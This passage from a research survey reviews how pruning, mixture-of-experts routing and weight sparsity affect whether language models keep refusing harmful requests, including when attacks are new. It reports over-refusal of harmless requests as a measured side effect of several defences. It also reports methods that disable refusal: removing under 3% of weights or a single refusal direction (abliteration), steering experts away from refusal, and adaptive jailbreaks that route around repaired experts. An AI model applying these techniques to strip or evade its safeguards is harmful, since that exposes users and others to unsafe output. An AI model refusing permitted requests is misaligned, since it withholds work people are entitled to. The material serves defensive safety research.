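*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives baseline results for five chat models, covering more pruning methods and higher sparsity. It compares magnitude pruning, WANDA and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Each method removed 20% or 50% of the weights. WANDA and SparseGPT were also tested in a 2:4 version, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights so that suitable hardware can run the model faster. GPT-4.1-mini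 rated the harmfulness of the answers to 300 harmful requests on a five-point scale, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Most requests are direct, so the results describe ordinary refusal better than resistance to new jailbreaks.

Pruning 20% of the weights barely changed attack success. Across the five models and three methods, it rose in six cases, fell in six and stayed the same in three, and the largest change was 1.7 percentage points. This shows that mild pruning does not generally make a model refuse more, but it does not refute the findings of Hasan and colleagues, who used disguised requests and pruned only the attention layers.

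Heavier pruning with WANDA or SparseGPT made every model less safe. At 50% sparsity, attack success rose in all ten comparisons, though some increases were under one percentage point. The 2:4 pattern also removes half the weights but raised attack success further in every case. For OLMo-2-7B pruned with WANDA, the rate was 3.0% before pruning, 3.7% at ordinary 50% sparsity and 21.7% with the 2:4 pattern. The percentage of weights removed is therefore a poor predictor of safety on its own.

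The 2:4 models also refused harmless questions more often in all ten comparisons. With SparseGPT, for example, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 0.1% to 4.4%, while attack success rose from 43.7% to 62.3%. These models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply less cautious, because a less cautious model would refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

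### When lost ability looks like safety

Magnitude pruning at 50% appears to show the opposite, since it reduced attack success in three of the five models, including the two in the table below. The table also gives scores on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Guessing on HellaSwag gives a score of 25%.

| Model | Pruning | Attack success | Mathematics | Passage endings |
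|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.7% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WANDA, 50% | 22.0% | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.3% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 14.3% | 40.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WANDA, 2:4 | 29.3% | 1.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Magnitude, 50% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 36.1% |

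Magnitude pruning lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, while SparseGPT raised it. But the magnitude-pruned model solved none of the mathematics problems and scored zero on a coding test. It probably produced few harmful answers because it produced few coherent answers of any kind, rather than because pruning had made it safer.

But a model can score low on mathematics and still look unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B also lost nearly all its mathematical ability under 2:4 WANDA pruning, yet attack success quadrupled. The WANDA-pruned model was still clearly better than the magnitude-pruned version at choosing the ending of a passage. Writing a harmful answer that satisfies the judge may require fluent prose more than arithmetic, so a study that tests capability only with difficult reasoning problems could misjudge whether a pruned model can still do harm.

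The result for Mistral-7B, the third model that magnitude pruning seemed to make safer, is harder to interpret. Attack success fell from 43.7% to 33.3%, and the model's score on passage endings fell only from 82.9% to 77.0%. But its mathematics score fell from 50.6% to 13.9%, so its harmful answers may just have been less useful. The judge rates harmfulness on a scale that does not separate refusals from failed attempts. Hasan and colleagues' rule would count failed attempts against the model, and the apparent gain might then disappear.

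### Pruning compared with other compression

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compared pruning with quantization on three 13-billion-parameter models, two of them chat models. They measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and robustness to altered text. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits preserved the original scores, but pruning to 50% sparsity in the 2:4 pattern lowered trustworthiness significantly. Because the SparseGPT results depended on the sample of text used for calibration, the researchers repeated those tests with three calibration sets. This dependence is another reason to compare several pruned versions of a model.

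This study is only indirect evidence about refusal, because its robustness tests mostly concern classification and its "refusal rate" counts any answer outside the expected set, such as a reply that neither agrees nor disagrees with a statement. It does compare training a small model with pruning a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat beat the 13-billion-parameter version by more than five points on robustness to altered and out-of-distribution text. Pruning the larger model to a similar size did not reproduce this advantage, and the results were inferior and inconsistent.

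*Compressed but Compromised* tests jailbreaks directly and supports the pattern that Hasan and colleagues found. Pruning 10% to 30% of the weights increased resistance, while heavier compression reduced it. Moderate quantization, down to 4 bits, also increased resistance, although it rounds the weights without aiming to set any to zero. If both treatments help, the benefit may come from slightly disturbing the trained model rather than from sparsity.

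Low-rank compression, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, offers a similar hint. *Decomposed Trust* reports that it generally made language models more robust to adversarial inputs, even though the smaller matrices need not contain any zeros. This does not contradict the theory of Barsbey and colleagues, in which compressible layers are fragile when a few directions dominate, because discarding a matrix's weaker directions does not strengthen the remaining ones.

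### Pruning that protects refusal

General pruning methods do not distinguish weights that support refusal from other weights. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested pruning that does. They started from Probe Pruning, which removes whole input channels (all the weights attached to one input of a layer) and can choose different channels for different prompts. It first runs a small sample of the tokens through a few layers to estimate which channels matter.

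Their version adds a safety check. Beforehand, it records how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarially worded requests. When new prompts arrive, it compares their pattern of activity, p, with the two stored patterns, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(c) × log[p(c) / q(c)], summed over the channels c

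If p is closer to the harmful pattern by more than a set margin, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, since these probably include the ones that produce refusals. Otherwise it prunes as usual.

With 30% of the channels removed, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 57% of the test prompts under this method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. The method's advantage was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The choice of channels therefore changed the refusal rate by up to 25 percentage points at the same nominal sparsity, far more than the gain Hasan and colleagues found from adding sparsity.

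The experiment provides little evidence about unseen attacks. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same collection as the prompts used to set up the safety check. Patel and colleagues also measured accuracy against the unpruned model's behaviour, so no pruned model could score above it. By that standard, their method let through roughly a quarter of the requests it should have refused, compared with about a third for Probe Pruning.

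Patel and colleagues also found that under Probe Pruning, the toxicity of LLaMA-2 Chat's answers peaked when 20% of the channels were removed and declined with further pruning. They caution that the decline may reflect flatter, less coherent text rather than greater safety.

A developer could also try to repair refusal after compression. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines how pruning and quantization change the refusal mechanism and proposes a lightweight correction intended to preserve the compressed model's usefulness. Repairing damage from compression is a different aim from using sparsity to make refusal generalize.

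### Removing weights that contribute to harmful answers

Pruning can also target harmful behaviour directly. Patel and colleagues note that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a similar share to make models safer. They suspected that chat models still contain small subnetworks, learned in pretraining, that produce harmful answers.

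To find these, they collected a model's own safe and unsafe answers and calculated a version of the WANDA score for each set. Their version counts activity only while the model is writing its answer, and ignores activity while it reads the prompt. Each weight then gets the ratio

importance = score on unsafe answers / (score on safe answers + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high ratio marks a weight that contributes much more to unsafe answers than to safe ones. The method deletes 10% of the weights in the component with the highest importance, recalculates the scores and repeats until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone. A more expensive version follows several possible sequences of deletions at once and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely and safe answers more likely.

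Si and colleagues tested the pruned models on plain harmful requests and on four families of attack that were absent from the pruning data. One family appends optimised strings, another evolves fluent prompts through repeated mutation, and two use a language model to rewrite the request. The table shows results on four models for the version that needs more compute. The fourth column is the unweighted average over the attack families, and the last is a quality score out of 10 for ordinary answers.

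| Model | Version | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of unseen attacks | Over-refusal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 22.8% | 51.0% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruned | 1.2% | 13.4% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Original | 8.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% | 7.40 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Pruned | 0.7% | 13.5% | 43.0% | 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 5.7% | 15.8% | 42.5% | 7.35 |
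| Gemma-7B | Pruned | 1.0% | 6.0% | 65.0% | 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Original | 20.2% | 59.2% | 43.0% | 8.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Pruned | 3.7% | 26.6% | 24.3% | 7.13 |

The generalization gap roughly halved in every model. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, this is probably partly because the models refused more often in general, since over-refusal rose by more than 20 points. Qwen1.5-7B comes closest to a fair comparison because its over-refusal rose by less than three points and its quality declined slightly. Its gap fell from 28 to 13 points. The Llama-3 model, whose earlier fine-tuning had weakened its refusals, improved on both kinds of refusal error but lost more quality.

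These results are much better than those of general pruning. The comparison is especially close for Mistral-7B because both studies used Instruct v0.2, which hardly changed when Hasan and colleagues applied ordinary WANDA pruning. Si and colleagues also removed 3% of its weights in a single uniform pass. Plain harmful requests still succeeded 11.2% of the time, and quality fell from 8.07 to 2.70. The benefit therefore came from choosing the right weights. The model remained about 97% dense, so this was a sparse intervention on a mostly dense model.

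It is less clear that the intervention had to be sparse, because the pruning method used information about which of the model's answers were unsafe, and Si and colleagues did not test a dense method, such as fine-tuning all the weights, with the same information. They compared their results on Mistral-7B with two defences that leave the model dense. Circuit Breakers did better than pruning on three of the four attack families but did worse on one type of rewriting, where attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% after pruning. It also refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test. The other defence, a long safety instruction added to each prompt, kept the attack success rate below 9% for every family and did better than pruning on three of the four, but it refused 59.7% of the harmless requests.

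Pruning seems to have changed how the model responded to harmful requests without impairing its understanding of them. The pruned Mistral-7B predicted the text of harmful requests almost as well as before, but it assigned much lower probability to the first token of a harmful answer and higher probability to phrases typical of refusals. All the deletions were in the output matrices of the attention layers and the second matrices of the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation after attention.

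The evaluation could make the pruned models look safer than they are. An answer to a plain request counted as unsafe only if a safety classifier flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer with a warning could pass as safe. Pruning made refusal phrases more likely, which would increase this error.

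The second problem is that Si and colleagues may have developed the Mistral-7B attack prompts against the original model and then replayed them against the pruned one, since they list the original model as the target of all four attacks in the set-up. If they did, the results show how well existing attacks transfer, not how well the pruned model resists an adaptive attacker.

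## Models built sparse: mixture-of-experts and sparse-weight transformers

A model built sparse learns to refuse with the sparsity already in place, so it avoids the damage from pruning weights after a model has learned to refuse. Mixture-of-experts models keep all their weights but use only some of them on each token. In weight-sparse transformers, training forces most of the weights to zero.

### How a router chooses experts

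In a dense transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks k of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's internal representation x by a learned matrix W, which gives each expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

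p = softmax(Wx)

output = Σ pₑ × Eₑ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest probabilities

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2 and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. If a rewording changes the scores to 0, 1, 2 and −1, the token goes to experts 2 and 3 instead, so a jailbreak can use weights that the plain request did not.

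Expert sparsity saves computation without making the model small. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them on each token. The statistical argument for sparsity therefore does not apply directly, because a mixture-of-experts model usually has more parameters than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation.

### Early results from image models

The first theory of robustness in mixture-of-experts models treated their large number of parameters as the advantage. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a smooth fit needs many parameters. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked whether parameters that add no computation would also help, and proved that they can for linear experts with fixed routing. Suppose the data fall into E groups that lie in perpendicular directions, and each expert handles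 one group. A single dense rule has to add all the experts' weights together. If the experts' weights are equally large, the dense rule's L2 norm is √E times that of each expert, which makes it √E times as sensitive. The result reverses for other data. For example, if two experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same targets, the best dense rule has zero weights and is less sensitive than the experts.

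Routing adds a further risk, because a small change to the input can swap two experts that the router scores almost equally. If the two experts' outputs differ, the model's output jumps. In tests on photographs, attacks changed many routing choices, yet the mixture made fewer errors than the dense model over a wide range of attack strengths. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that the experts swapped in this way give similar outputs. The mixture also started with some advantages, since it used 39% more computation per image and had an error rate of 17.8% on clean images, compared with 19.3% for the dense model. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that in small mixture-of-experts image models, the experts were much easier to attack than the router.

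Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, claimed that mixtures also generalize better to new kinds of image. On eight datasets, their mixture beat a dense vision transformer that used similar compute by 0.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When they trained both models on paintings alone, the average gain on five other styles was only about half a point. In their theory, an architecture helps if its structure suits the invariant cues and hurts if it suits the spurious ones. For refusal, a mixture would therefore need experts that divide prompts by intent, since dividing them by wording could make generalization worse.

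### Changing the route without repairing the experts

In the four-expert example, suppose expert 1 tends to produce refusals and expert 3 tends to produce harmful answers. Refusal training can correct expert 3, or it can make the router send the disguised prompts to expert 1. Both reduce the training loss and the measured attack success rate. But rerouting leaves expert 3 unchanged, so a new attack that reaches it may succeed.

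Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. To test for it, they fine-tuned all the parameters of OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model, to refuse jailbreaks. They then forced the fine-tuned model to route each prompt as the original model had. The table shows attack success, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and includes their own method, RASA.

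| Attack family | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original route | RASA | RASA, original route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 53% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
| Nested stories | 90% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 4% |
| Persuasion | 76% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 4% |

Restoring the route undid more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning in every family. Some of this loss may instead have occurred because the experts and router had adapted to each other and the old route disrupted them. Liang and colleagues also accept that full fine-tuning partly repaired the experts, because attack success stayed below its original level.

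RASA trains the experts and the router separately. It starts with pairs of prompts, each containing a harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. Every expert gets the score

Δ = how often the expert is active on disguised prompts − how often it is active on plain ones

The method fine-tunes the highest-scoring 10% to 15% of experts to produce refusals while the router stays fixed. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route disguised prompts like plain ones, and repeats both steps. The router training resembles the consistency training of Shah and colleagues, but is applied to routes instead of activations. Most of the benefit came from the fine-tuned experts. Copying them into the original model without the retrained router reduced attack success from 90% to 26%.

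### RASA on attacks left out of training

Liang and colleagues trained separate models against each of three attack families and tested them on all three, so two families were unseen each time. The second model in the table is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Family in training | Altered characters | Nested stories | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
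| OLMoE | None | 53% | 90% | 76% | 17% |
| OLMoE | Altered characters | 0% | 82% | 80% | 12% |
| OLMoE | Nested stories | 62% | 0% | 84% | 12% |
| OLMoE | Persuasion | 61% | 42% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen3 | None | 96% | 96% | 91% | 5% |
| Qwen3 | Altered characters | 0% | 50% | 82% | 12% |
| Qwen3 | Nested stories | 98% | 0% | 81% | 9% |
| Qwen3 | Persuasion | 100% | 94% | 0% | 16% |

RASA always stopped the attack family it was trained on. In the 12 tests on unseen families, attack success fell in six and rose in six, and only two of the drops were large. These results show little of the cross-attack generalization that Liang and colleagues describe. In their analysis, the sets of experts selected for any two families shared 31% to 38% of their combined members, well above the 7% expected by chance. But each family also relied on many experts of its own, which may explain why the defense generalized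 so little.

Less selective training did better on unseen attacks but worse on harmless requests. The next table compares three ways of training OLMoE against altered characters.

| Parameters trained | Nested stories (unseen) | Persuasion (unseen) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by RASA | 82% | 80% | 12% |
| As many experts, chosen at random | 4% | 16% | 34% |
| All parameters | 0% | 2% | 72% |

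Random selection's surprisingly good result here comes from its best run. In its other runs, over-refusal was between 36% and 93%. Full fine-tuning also reduced OLMoE's score on school mathematics from 62% to 19%. Because none of these comparisons holds over-refusal equal, they cannot establish whether the sparser repair generalizes better or worse. However, they show that concentrating the repair on the experts one attack activates can make it specific to that attack.

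Training on all three attack families together reduced attack success to 2% or less for each. The same families succeeded against OLMoE 1%, 3% and 13% of the time on a separate set of new harmful requests. Over-refusal rose to 24% in both models.

The best evidence for RASA comes from an adaptive attack. Liang and colleagues optimised strings of characters to obtain harmful answers while avoiding the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. Training did not include optimised strings, so this attack family was unseen as well, but the result covers only one attack on one model. Another adaptive attack, which spreads a request over several conversation turns, still succeeded 80% of the time.

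### How far refusal depends on particular experts

Repairing a few experts makes most sense if refusal depends on only a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied this in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, using OLMoE, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. They steered each model away from refusal with a signal taken from either a whole layer or one expert, and measured how many harmful requests it answered. These are the results without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request.

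| Model | No steering | Whole layer | One expert in the same layer | One expert in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46% | 92% | 45% | 88% |
| OLMoE | 64% | 90% | 87% | 91% |

Averaged over all models and system prompts, steering with one expert reached 78% of the whole-layer rate when the expert could come from any layer, and 54% when it had to come from the same layer. These averages overstate what one expert contributes because they count requests the model would have answered anyway, and no steering would score about 27%. In Mixtral, the expert from the same layer had no effect, while one from another layer had nearly the full effect. This result shows that a single expert can influence refusal, but not that refusal depends on it.

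Some of the refusal signal also bypasses the experts. Adding a system prompt about being safe made steering with one expert from the same layer much weaker in GPT-OSS, and the steering still did nothing in Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest, but have not directly tested, that the experts hold refusal learned in training while the attention layers carry refusal prompted by instructions. If they are right, repairing experts would leave part of the refusal mechanism untouched.

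Important experts are also hard to identify from routing alone. GPT-OSS was the only model in which experts that the router used at different rates for harmful and harmless prompts were better steering targets than randomly chosen ones. RASA relies on a related statistic, but compares disguised requests with plain ones. Liang and colleagues did check their selection in OLMoE against a second method, which traces each expert's effect on the output, and found considerable overlap.

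Mixtral showed the least sign of specialized safety experts, and its design may explain this.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Parameters per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 176 million |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 4 | 24.9 million |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.3 million |

If the router spreads its work evenly, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, twice the share of an expert in the other two models. Each Mixtral expert therefore has to handle a wider range of text, and it has the capacity to do so. Mixtral's router can choose only 28 pairs from its eight experts, whereas a router that picks eight experts from 64 has more than four billion possible groups. Marbut and colleagues found that the differences in routing between harmful and harmless prompts were spread more widely across Mixtral's experts than across those of the other two models. The gap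 between the models shrank when the researchers counted every expert used for a token instead of only the top one, and under one system prompt OLMoE's routing was just as diffuse as Mixtral's. The three models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest that expert size is the reason.

### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Weight sparsity constrains a model more directly, since it limits the connections available to every computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

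Gao and colleagues trained sparse-weight transformers to make the models easier to understand. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit, or connected part of the model, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. If researchers found a refusal circuit that small, they might be able to see whether it responds to a request's intent or to its wording.

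A simple circuit can still be fragile. One such circuit determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close nested lists wrongly in that case. Sparsity made this weakness easier to find but did not remove it, and the same inputs also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

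These models were trained only on Python code and had no refusal training, so they cannot be used to test refusal. Gao and colleagues propose studying refusal by training a sparse model to mirror part of a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues the work on understanding weight-sparse models, but there is no known test of their refusal. One obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability.

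### The missing matched comparison

A fair test of the hypothesis would train a dense and a sparse model on the same text with the same amount of computation, give both the same refusal training, and test both on types of attack absent from that training. We found no such comparison for mixture-of-experts or sparse-weight models, but it is feasible at a small scale. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained a dense version of one transformer design and versions at four levels of weight sparsity, from 25% to 90%, although their task was to predict steps in formal proofs.

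*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this for refusal. It fine-tuned mixtures and dense models on the same instructions, with and without 500 examples of harmful requests and refusals. The mixtures were about as safe as dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and their safety improved more when the training included refusals. But the test used only plain harmful requests, and one mixture and its dense counterpart started from different pretrained models. The safety test also left out the best-matched pair, which had the same pretraining data and computation per token.

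The text classification tests did include that pair. Across all the pairs, the mixtures were on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate on adversarial examples and 1.9 points more on text rewritten in other styles. Their advantage on ordinary text was smaller, so better general ability does not fully explain the result. However, the mixtures had more total parameters, and Chen and colleagues could not completely separate the effect of routing from that of size.

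Comparing released chat models cannot show whether sparsity makes refusal generalize, because the models also differ in their pretraining data, their refusal training and the attacks their developers prepared them for. These differences can easily hide an effect of sparsity. GPT-OSS and OLMoE are both mixture-of-experts models that use an eighth of their experts on each token, but without steering or a system prompt, GPT-OSS answered 10% of the harmful requests that Marbut and colleagues used and OLMoE answered 64%.

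Researchers could compare Mixtral with a small dense model that uses about as much compute per token or with a large one that has as many total parameters. If Mixtral refused unseen attacks better than the small model, the cause could be either its sparsity or its extra parameters. A controlled experiment would need dense models of both sizes to separate these two causes.

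## Where refusal sits in a dense model, and whether concentration makes it fragile

Even in a dense model, refusal may depend on only a few of the weights. A small, dedicated refusal mechanism might generalize well, or it might leave an attacker with only one thing to defeat. Researchers have measured this concentration in different units (weights, directions and components), which is why their percentages look inconsistent.

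### A few percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusal but for little else, by comparing each weight's importance on refusals with its importance on ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised attack success on plain harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

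They also measured how concentrated refusal is in terms of rank. A weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices that each add one pattern to the layer's output, and its rank is the number of these simple matrices. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096, or about 2.5%, also disabled most refusals.

These figures measure only the part of the model that serves refusal alone, but refusal also uses parts that serve other tasks. When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 35%. Some overlap is expected, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Information about harm is also widespread. A linear probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy in over half of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

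Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, measured whole units (neurons and channels) instead of single weights. Removing the 1.3% of units that served only safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success from 18% to 84% without a system prompt. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised it from 29% to 93%. They argue that a few units are enough because refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, and they see this concentration as an advantage because a developer can protect those units. In their experiments, freezing 7.5% of the units preserved refusal while the model was fine-tuned on new tasks.

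Wei, Huang and colleagues had less success freezing individual weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attack success was 94% whether they froze nearly half of the weights or none. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. They also found that pruning the weights least important for refusal made the model a little more resistant to attack, whereas pruning weights at random made it less safe.

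### From one direction to several

A model represents each token at each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests and called it the refusal direction. When they suppressed this direction, chat models answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

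Many weights can contribute to the signal that refusal produces, even if that signal lies along one direction among thousands of dimensions. The single direction therefore doesn't imply that refusal is concentrated in fewer than 3% of the weights.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that other directions also control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any positive mixture of the directions in a set also controlled refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect one another, because later layers mix them. They therefore looked for directions that kept their strength at every layer when another was suppressed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing four or more of these together disabled refusal more often than suppressing the original direction.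 Suppressing one direction can therefore disable refusal even though others contribute to it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, but steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest that this is because the kinds share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

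### The components behind one direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model produce the refusal direction. They counted each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as one component. For each of four models, they found the layer at which suppressing the direction disabled refusal most often. They then searched for a smaller set of earlier components where suppressing the direction in their outputs alone would have nearly the same effect.

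| Model | Components selected | Share of earlier components | Share of full effect | Attack success using only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

These shares are compatible with the 3% figure for weights. Each component contains millions of weights, and only a few of them may serve refusal alone. These weights could be spread across many components that all contribute to the same direction.

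The excluded components also carry part of the refusal signal in Qwen3-4B and Mistral. Suppressing the direction only in those components made the models comply with 34.6% and 17.8% of harmful requests. A developer who protected only the selected components would therefore leave another way to weaken refusal. Siu and colleagues claim only that their sets are sufficient to reproduce the effect of suppressing one direction, and smaller or different sets might also work. The same caution applies to the single experts that influence refusal in mixture-of-experts models.

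Siu and colleagues also report that the refusal direction is sparse in its dimensions. Using only 51% to 54% of its coordinates in the selected components preserved 86% to 99% of the full effect. This is weak evidence of concentration because of how they chose the coordinates. They kept the largest ones until these accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. If the coordinates were random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 55% would be enough, so the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one. As a control, they rotated the direction at random, and suppression then had almost no effect. But a rotated direction no longer points towards refusal, so suppression would probably have failed even if the original direction were not sparse.

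### The single point of failure

If refusal depends on one signal, an attacker who can remove that signal can disable refusal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that removing one direction reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 100% to about 20%. It concludes that ordinary safety training creates isolated pathways for refusal instead of building safety into the rest of the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest measuring how brittle a model's safety is by the sparsity of its safety-critical regions.

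This is a real danger for open-weight models, because anyone can alter their weights and activations. But someone who can only write prompts cannot choose which weights to delete. Concentration could explain jailbreaks only if prompts suppress the same signal, and do so more easily because refusal is concentrated.

Suppose a model has four refusal mechanisms, and a new prompt has a 50% chance of getting past each. If the mechanisms fail independently, the prompt gets past all four about 6% of the time. If all four respond to the same cue in the wording, they fail together, and the prompt succeeds 50% of the time, as it would against one mechanism. In both cases, someone tampering with the model has to disable four mechanisms instead of one. Spreading refusal out therefore makes tampering harder, but it protects against new prompts only if the mechanisms respond to different cues.

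### What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

Jailbreaks do weaken the refusal signal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified a few features that influenced refusal across seven categories of harm, seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B. They then took disguised harmful requests and had GPT-4o rewrite them plainly. Successful jailbreaks lowered the activity of the refusal features, relative to the plain version, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. Failed jailbreaks lowered it by only 18% and 10%. (The same features later served as inputs to a harm detector.)

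Prompts can affect other refusal signals too. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of characters to weaken one of the independent directions they had found, and these strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four families of jailbreak weakened the refusal direction in three models. When the researchers restored the direction to its usual strength for harmful requests, nearly all of the attacks failed. However, adding this direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might stop a jailbreak regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

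None of these experiments shows that concentration caused the failures, because the refusal signal would also be weak if the model had not recognised the request as harmful. Yeo and colleagues found evidence that refusal depends on this recognition. When they suppressed features for specific kinds of harm, the activity of the refusal features fell by about half. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks also reduced the activity of the harm features by 49%, so recognition may have failed first. In Llama the reduction was only 10%, which suggests that the jailbreaks mainly disrupted the step from recognising harm to refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

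### Training with the refusal direction suppressed

A more direct test is to make refusal less concentrated and see whether unseen attacks succeed less often. Yu and colleagues did this with refusal-feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus a few harmless ones that sound risky. For some of the harmful requests, they suppressed the refusal direction during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. They recalculated the direction every few steps because training changes it, and stopped suppressing it after training.

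The baselines for ReFAT were refusal training on the same data and continuous adversarial training, which changes the numbers that represent the input tokens in whichever way most encourages a harmful answer. The table's prompt attacks column is the unweighted average over four families: optimised strings, repeated rewriting by a second model, evolved prompts and handwritten templates. Three safety classifiers judged the answers.

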